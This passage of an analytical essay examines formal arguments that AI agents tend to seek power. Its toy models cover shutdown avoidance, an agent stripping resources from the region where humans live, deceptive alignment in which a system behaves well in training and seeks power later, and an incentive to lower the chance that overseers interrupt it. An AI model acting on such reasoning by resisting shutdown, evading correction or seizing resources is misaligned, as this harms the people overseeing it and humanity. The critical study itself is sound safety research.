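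This fits Tarsney's remark about agents that have preferences about their own actions. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action, we can't be certain that it will ever take that kind of action, so no goal is absolutely convergent. Tarsney is less sure that this affects the weaker senses of convergence. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it seems natural to think that it is just as likely to be averse to seeking power as to be attracted to it. Such an agent might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

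However, permutation symmetry over the six outcomes assumes much more than that someone could care about tickets. It treats reaching the coast with one ticket and reaching it with the other as no more alike than reaching the coast and staying at home, whereas most people who buy train tickets care mainly about where they end up.

Suppose instead that travellers have independent uniform utilities for the three destinations. Half of them also dislike using the pass, which lowers its value by 0.1, and the other half like using it, which raises its value by 0.1. About 11% of those who dislike the pass buy the surprise ticket, so 94% of all travellers still take the pass. If the like or dislike changed the pass's value by 1 instead, it would decide every choice, and 50% would take the pass. Gallow is right that we shouldn't exclude preferences about acts, and including them rules out absolute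 convergence. But how much they weaken a prediction depends on how strong they are compared with preferences about results.

### Preferences over whole histories

The same issue arises in an online debate about coherence arguments, such as the earlier argument from needless losses to expected utility maximisation. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which may be maximising expected utility perfectly if it wants to twitch in exactly that way.

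To see how the description of outcomes affects convergence, suppose a machine presses one of two buttons, left or right, ten times. If it presses left first, the control panel disconnects, a lamp stays dark and later presses do nothing. If it presses right first, the panel stays connected, and each of the nine later presses turns the lamp red or green. Suppose also that the machine has a favourite outcome, and that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite.

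| What goals can be about | Outcomes if disconnected | Outcomes if connected | Chance of staying connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final colour | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The sequence of presses | 512 | 512 | 50% |

The machine and the panel are the same in every row. If goals are about the whole sequence of colours, keeping control of the lamp is useful for nearly all of them. Control of the lamp doesn't help with goals about presses, because the machine can achieve any of them with a disconnected panel, and the best sequence of presses for a randomly chosen goal would look like twitching.

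Some goals about colours are also goals about presses, since the presses determine the colours. But a goal that concerns only colours must give the same utility to all 512 sequences that begin by disconnecting the panel. Such utility functions have zero volume in the space of all utility functions over presses, so they have probability zero if utilities are independent and uniform. We could give them positive probability, but permutation symmetry would then require the same probability for goals that give equal utility to any other 512 sequences. Imposing permutation symmetry on a chosen description is therefore a substantive assumption about what agents want.

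A mixture of the two kinds of goal is often more realistic. If four in five machines have goals about the sequence of colours and the rest have goals about presses, about 90% stay connected. The Arbital article favours goals with short descriptions, but doing so would not remove goals about presses, since "alternate left and right" is very short.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The example of the panel supports Shah's logic. Learning that the machine maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict whether it will stay connected until we also learn that its preferences concern the lamp. With that added premise, the prediction can be very reliable. The premise needs separate evidence, such as what people build the machine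 to do.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad uses the division of outcomes to challenge the theorems of Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right or a permanent shutdown state. Each room has several connected states, so most reward functions favour entering a room over shutting down.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem about actions then implies that, for most distributions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room.

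Dividing shutdown into several states reverses the result of the earlier example with three final states. In that example, carrying on led to A or B, and shutdown had the highest reward in one third of arrangements. If shutdown instead consists of three states, in which the machine counts white, black or brown sheep, there are five final states, each equally likely to be the best. An agent that can choose any of the five is best off in shutdown with probability 3/5. With k shutdown states, the probability is k/(k + 2), so 98 shutdown states would raise it to 98%.

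Thorstad argues that either response to this example causes trouble for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat would be easy to remove, because we could teach artificial agents about Dreamland and they would willingly stay there. Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a large network of states makes no more difference to an agent than a single state, we can infer little about whether the agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents it as a single state.

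Accepting the first response would be a mistake. If dividing shutdown into more states could make an agent safe, then dividing A into more states could make it dangerous again, even though neither the world nor the agent had changed.

The best reply develops the second response by counting only the differences between states that the goals in question are likely to be about. If the three kinds of sheep-counting always have nearly the same value, they are nearly tied whenever one of them is best. Under a distribution that treats shutdown, A and B alike, one of them is best about one third of the time, just as with a single shutdown state. By the same standard, A and B can remain separate if A is a world full of factories and B is a world covered in forest.

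An agent that carries on can usually count sheep too. If its goal concerns only the counting, not where it happens, carrying on offers everything Dreamland does and more, which ranks it higher by inclusion. Dreamland can be better only for an agent that cares about being there or finds some drawback in carrying on.

This reply preserves the prediction, but it requires a premise about how agents value states, which doesn't follow from the structure of the environment. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, concludes that we can no longer use most of Turner and colleagues' results once we discuss how agents evaluate states. That conclusion is too strong, because if an agent values several states identically and they offer the same further options, we can often merge them and apply the theorems to the simpler model. The theorems then support a conditional prediction about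 agents whose goals distinguish the states that the model distinguishes.

### Regions an agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares state their assumption about goals openly. Their model divides the universe into regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions' final states:

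U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term has the same value whatever state the region is in. Anything the agent does there is then purely instrumental.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that produces new resources without any permanent cost in resources. It is meant to represent actions that pay for themselves, as building solar panels does. The paper proves three theorems about an agent that could have one:

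- **Theorem 1:** If the agent is indifferent to the region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused for the cheap lunch, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- **Theorem 2:** If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the new resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
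- **Theorem 3:** The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

The paper illustrates these results with a "Bit Universe", in which every region contains bits that are 0, 1 or permanently disordered. Burning a 0 or a 1 disorders it and yields a unit of energy, which the agent can spend to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but weights regions differently.

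Suppose region h contains three 1s, each worth w to the agent. Another region contains three 0s, and a 1 there would be worth 1. The agent starts without any energy and has three plans worth considering:

| Plan | Change in utility | Best if |
|---|---|---|
| Burn all three bits in h and turn all three 0s into 1s | 3 − 3w | w is below 0.5 |
| Burn one bit in h and one of the 0s, and turn the other two 0s into 1s | 2 − w | w is between 0.5 and 1 |
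| Burn one of the 0s and turn another into a 1 | 1 | w is above 1 |

With w at 0.4, the agent cares about h but still destroys everything in it. Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent will take something from h if w is below 2/3, because the extra energy would be worth 2 elsewhere and it could lose at most 3w in h. The agent actually takes something whenever w is below 1. Above 1, it leaves h alone only because h is already exactly as it wants. If h contained several 0s, the agent would burn them or turn them into 1s until at most one was left.

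Benson-Tilsen and Soares use h to represent the region where people live. They argue that an agent with no preferences about this region would leave it alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find such a net loss implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in biomass. Richer resources elsewhere would not protect the region, because the agent could take both. It would trade with people only as long as trade brought in more resources than taking them by other means.

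The model has acknowledged limits. It assumes that regions have sharp boundaries and that the agent can find the best of all possible strategies, neither of which is true of real regions or agents. It also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent the agent's destruction only crudely, for instance by removing the agent's ability to affect anything once certain regions enter certain states.

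Thorstad finds the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares such an agent to a coffee drinker who cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The weight of region h comes from outside the model. If it is high enough, the agent moves resources into h instead of out of it. Thorstad also suggests that designers could make an agent sensitive to moral constraints on how it pursues its goals.

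The Bit Universe can't represent some of these constraints. For example, an agent that objects to taking resources without permission cares about more than the final number of 1s. If each region's state also recorded whether the agent had permission, Theorem 3 would still apply. But the difference between a region's best and worst states would include the agent's objection to taking the resources. The theorem wouldn't predict that the agent takes them unless the gain elsewhere exceeded that whole difference.

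## From most possible goals to the goals agents will have

In the Bit Universe, whether the agent stripped a region depended on how much it cared about that region, and nothing in the model settled that. The other results have the same limit. They describe what most possible goals would favour, but a forecast about a real system depends on the goals it will actually have. An argument that gets from one to the other needs five premises:

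1. **Convergence:** most possible final goals favour some means X over the alternatives the agent will face.
2. **Orthogonality:** almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend, or check before deployment that they have succeeded.
4. **Random draw:** the goals a system ends up with resemble a draw from a distribution that treats outcomes alike.
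5. **Rationality:** the system pursues its goals competently enough to choose X when they favour it.

Together these premises imply that the system will probably pursue X. But the fourth premise does not follow from the second and third. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Alignment difficulty implies that developers often fail to give a system the goals they intend, but the goals it ends up with may still tend to be closer to the intended ones than goals chosen at random.

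Tarsney avoids the fourth premise by drawing a more cautious conclusion. If most possible goals favour seeking power, and neither intelligence nor training guarantees an exception, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a new system won't seek power. He allows that real systems may predictably have goals that make them disinclined to seek power, or goals so close to ours that their power would be benign. He is also unsure that alignment will be hard.

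An argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that a superhuman system's pursuit of power would be disastrous. According to Tarsney, losing control to such a system might be a catastrophe in itself, the system might use its power for goals that harm us, or its best route to power might involve killing or enslaving people who could threaten it.

### Promoting a goal compared with what

Sharadin challenges the convergence premise as Bostrom states it. Bostrom says convergent values "increase the chances" of achieving a goal, but an increase must be measured against a baseline, and Sharadin gives a counterexample for each of the usual baselines. The counterexamples concern Artie, an academic looking for a job and then for tenure.

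- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get the job unless he does something, such as sending an email to follow up. Doing nothing then secures the job, but on this baseline it can't promote Artie's goal, because it is no better than itself.
- **Not doing the act in question.** Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would secure the job, and Artie would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then doesn't count as promoting the goal, even though it guarantees success.
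- **The chance just beforehand.** Artie's chance of tenure is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He will very probably publish regularly, so his overall chance is 91%. Publishing sporadically then counts as working against tenure, though it is far better than not publishing.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only relative to some specified alternative. This divides Bostrom's claim about resources into several claims. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but pursuing them for that reason is dangerous only if an agent has no other options, and a guaranteed basic income would give it one. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with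 one dollar as with a million, and having a million dollars would work against a person's goal of being middle-class.

On the other account Sharadin considers, which is based on fit, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Holding more resources doesn't by itself make the world more like one in which someone has counted all the sand on a beach. On this account, acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal only if the goal's content involves them.

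One could reply that goals such as calculating the digits of π are open-ended, so more resources always help. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even when a goal is open-ended, *pursuing* extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways.

These objections apply more to Bostrom's sentence than to the formal definitions of convergence, which already compare one option with another. They do show that anyone applying the definitions has to say which options an agent will face. In the gum example, an expected utility maximiser that is 99.9% sure of getting its gum would still have a use for more money if the money could raise that probability. But it would accept at most a 0.1% risk of losing the gum to get the money, because the money could raise the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

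### If the random draw were granted

If real goals resembled a random draw, the chance that an agent takes the higher of two ranked options would, by definition, be at least one half under weak convergence, more than one half under strict convergence and 1 under absolute convergence.

The premise might also hold only some of the time. Let w be the probability that training fails so badly that the agent's goals resemble a random draw, s the higher option's share among random agents, and q the probability that an agent takes the higher option if training succeeds. The overall probability is

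P = w·s + (1 − w)·q

The table assumes that successful training always prevents the higher choice, so q is zero.

| Chance that goals resemble a random draw | Weak | Strict | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | at least 50% | more than 50% | 100% |
| 10% | at least 5% | more than 5% | 10% |
| 1% | at least 0.5% | more than 0.5% | 1% |

The forecast therefore depends at least as much on alignment difficulty as on the strength of convergence, because moving from weak to absolute convergence can at most double the guaranteed minimum, while w could have almost any value.

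Tarsney points out that precise probabilities may not matter much, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a confident prediction before taking precautions, and it would apply to much lower probabilities too. But, as with the combined ticket, the half that seek power can consist almost entirely of indifferent agents that choose at random, and a slight drawback would deter them. A 50/50 chance is worrying if the agents that seek power would do so despite some drawback.

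Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs more than Goal Realization (that certain things are useful for many goals) and Goal Pursuit (that many agents would pursue them). It also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid every month, but hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not just because they expect to fail. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also discusses the possibility that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

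Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They most directly support a claim about avoiding shutdown, which would explain why we couldn't easily stop a system already trying to disempower us, but they don't show that a system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad finds no detailed argument for this. An agent that wants to save the whales also has reason to increase its POWER.

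This criticism applies to all three senses of convergence, since none of them measures how much an agent would sacrifice for the higher option.

### Whether an agent could easily have had other values

Thorstad's most general objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. In the example with two rooms and a shutdown state, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each and everything else at 0. It will shut down because it acts on the values it has, even though most permutations of those values would make it enter a room instead.

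The permutations are relevant only if the agent could easily have had different values, so that many similar agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers with the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who likes robbery and thinks helping is terrible, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way.

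Adding more possible crimes raises the share of permutations that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one. If Thorstad could also blackmail or murder the old lady, there would be 24 ways to assign four different values to the four acts, and 18 of them would make some crime the best choice. The share would rise from one half to three quarters.

The objection is convincing whenever we know something about how an agent got its values. We know a great deal about how people are raised, so we would never apply permutation symmetry to them. The case against applying it to AI systems therefore depends on how much we know about the effects of training. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make. The claim that designers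 will find it too hard to choose a suitable reward function needs a separate argument.

Thorstad accepts that training produces some unintended goals. One agent, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But an agent can have slightly wrong goals without being dangerous. For example, it might care a little too much about people drinking green tea. An agent willing to disempower humanity would have to give far too little weight to the harm this would cause, or value something else so highly that the gains outweighed the harm.

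Thorstad thinks more capable systems are less likely to go that far wrong, because they understand what people mean. Asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, the language model GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what would motivate a system acting on its own. Zhou and Ackerman found that language models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly, which is a reason to be careful about inferring motives from a model's answers.

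### Procedures that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli weaken the rationality premise by dropping the assumption that agents behave optimally. They consider any procedure that takes parameters, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the parameters turns every case where it favours the first set into a case where it favours the second.

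In a simplified Pac-Man, the game can end with a ghost killing the player, with a cherry or with an apple. Maximising utility is only one of several procedures that favour survival. In the table, an assignment gives the three endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | survives under 4 of 6 assignments |
| Pick an outcome at random | survives with probability 2/3 under every assignment |
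| Read a number from 1 to 6, and pick death only if it is 1 | survives for 5 of 6 numbers |
| Always pick death | never survives, and cannot be retargeted |

Turner and Tadepalli then consider learning in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. An older algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever the reward function, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to other rooms. A better algorithm might also learn to reach a sword a few rooms away. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room for the key there, the key must have a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would make the algorithm train an agent that leaves to get the sword.

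Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can apply to many tasks. This would explain why weak systems show no dangerous tendency to stay switched on, since they can't yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to do so.

The result depends on what can be retargeted. A player in this game has five first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If the rewards are assigned to the moves themselves, a procedure that takes the most rewarding move will choose one of the four fatal ones under at least four fifths of the permutations of those rewards. If the rewards are instead assigned to where the player ends up, most permutations favour survival.

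Retargetability resolves the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about permutations. The theorem is still based on counting parameter settings, which developers don't choose at random. Turner accepted a similar limit when discussing the earlier results with readers of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, and denied making any claim about which variants of an objective people are likely to specify.

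### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the random draw more directly. It considers only the training-compatible goal set, meaning the goals under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. Its behaviour in training fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

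Now suppose that after training, an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there appeared in training. Swapping the rewards of two such states has no effect on how well a goal fits the training data. The proof compares shutdown, which pays its reward once, with a state s to which the agent can keep returning. Let V be the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted. If the agent values the future enough, V is greater than 1, and the proof has three steps:

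1. If shutting down is optimal, its reward is at least V times the reward of s, and so is the higher of the two.
2. Swapping the two rewards gives the higher one to s, where the agent can collect it repeatedly. Shutting down is then no longer optimal.
3. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that favour carrying on.

At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 99% if there are 99 suitable states. A patient agent has more of these states to choose from. A state two steps away where the agent can stay is suitable only if the discount rate is above 0.5, and one eleven steps away only if the rate is above about 0.84.

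This improves on counting all possible goals, because it shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown. However, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal uniformly from the compatible set. Training data don't constrain rewards in states the agent never visited, so this assumption again amounts to drawing those rewards at random. CoinRun suggests that real training is more selective. Most reward functions in the compatible set would reward arbitrary things in new levels, but the agent learned a wrong goal that people could understand and kept doing something close to what it had done before.

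Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative. The second assumption makes continuing to run more attractive, since it can never lower the agent's total reward. If most states had negative rewards, an agent might prefer to shut down at once.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how power-seeking could arise without assuming that goals are drawn at random. A system with undesirable goals might behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Once it noticed that training had ended, it could seek power more directly. But a system with the intended goals would also behave well and earn high rewards. The argument explains how dangerous goals could survive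 training, but to show that they are likely, we would need a reason to think training produces them more often than harmless ones.

### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner wrote the 2023 note on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, which dismisses the post's results as "practically irrelevant to alignment". The note gives reasons that bear on several of the premises:

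- A reward function is not a goal. The post counted reward functions and treated each as a goal an agent might have.
- Real-world policies are not optimal, so a result about optimal policies may not describe what a trained system does.
- During training, reward usually serves to update the network that chooses the actions. Rewarding an action makes similar actions more likely, but it doesn't follow that the system comes to want reward.

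CoinRun illustrates the first and third reasons. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the agent learned to reach the end of the level.

Turner's criticism is about the post on optimal policies. The note says that the paper on retargetability treats reward more realistically. In that paper, a reward function can be just an input to training, and the agent need not try to maximise it. Tarsney's utility functions represent an agent's own final goals, so the distinction between rewards and goals doesn't affect his proofs. It does affect any attempt to justify his distribution by citing the variety of reward functions that developers might use.

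Turner also criticises other counting arguments, including prominent ones about deceptive AI, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One reader replied that the people best known for such arguments don't endorse the version Turner criticises, which counts functions.

### Incentives without a distribution over goals

One way around these difficulties is to derive an incentive from the structure of a single goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a system whose goal takes time to achieve and whose overseers could interrupt it. Let X be how much of the goal it expects to achieve without interruption, v the probability of an interruption and L the expected loss if one occurs. It can then expect to achieve

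X − v·L

If L is positive and nothing else changes, a lower v is better for the system whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't require counting possible goals. Suppose a system's long project has a 2% chance of an interruption that would halve the project's value. The risk reduces the expected value by 1%.

The argument depends heavily on two conditions. The system must need to keep running to achieve its goal, and it must see no benefit in being corrected. If it expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make, L can be negative, and the system has reason to welcome their interventions. The argument also assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't cover agents whose preferences have the kind of gaps Thornley describes.

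Clark accepts that the basic claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met, and that knowing the direction of an incentive without its strength isn't enough to predict behavior. The system in the example would give up at most 1% of the project's value to avoid interruption, and would do nothing if every way of avoiding it required giving up more. This incentive is instrumental pressure in Yudkowsky's sense, a reason that other considerations may outweigh. To predict how a real system would respond to it, we would still need to know what else the system cares about and whether it values correction.
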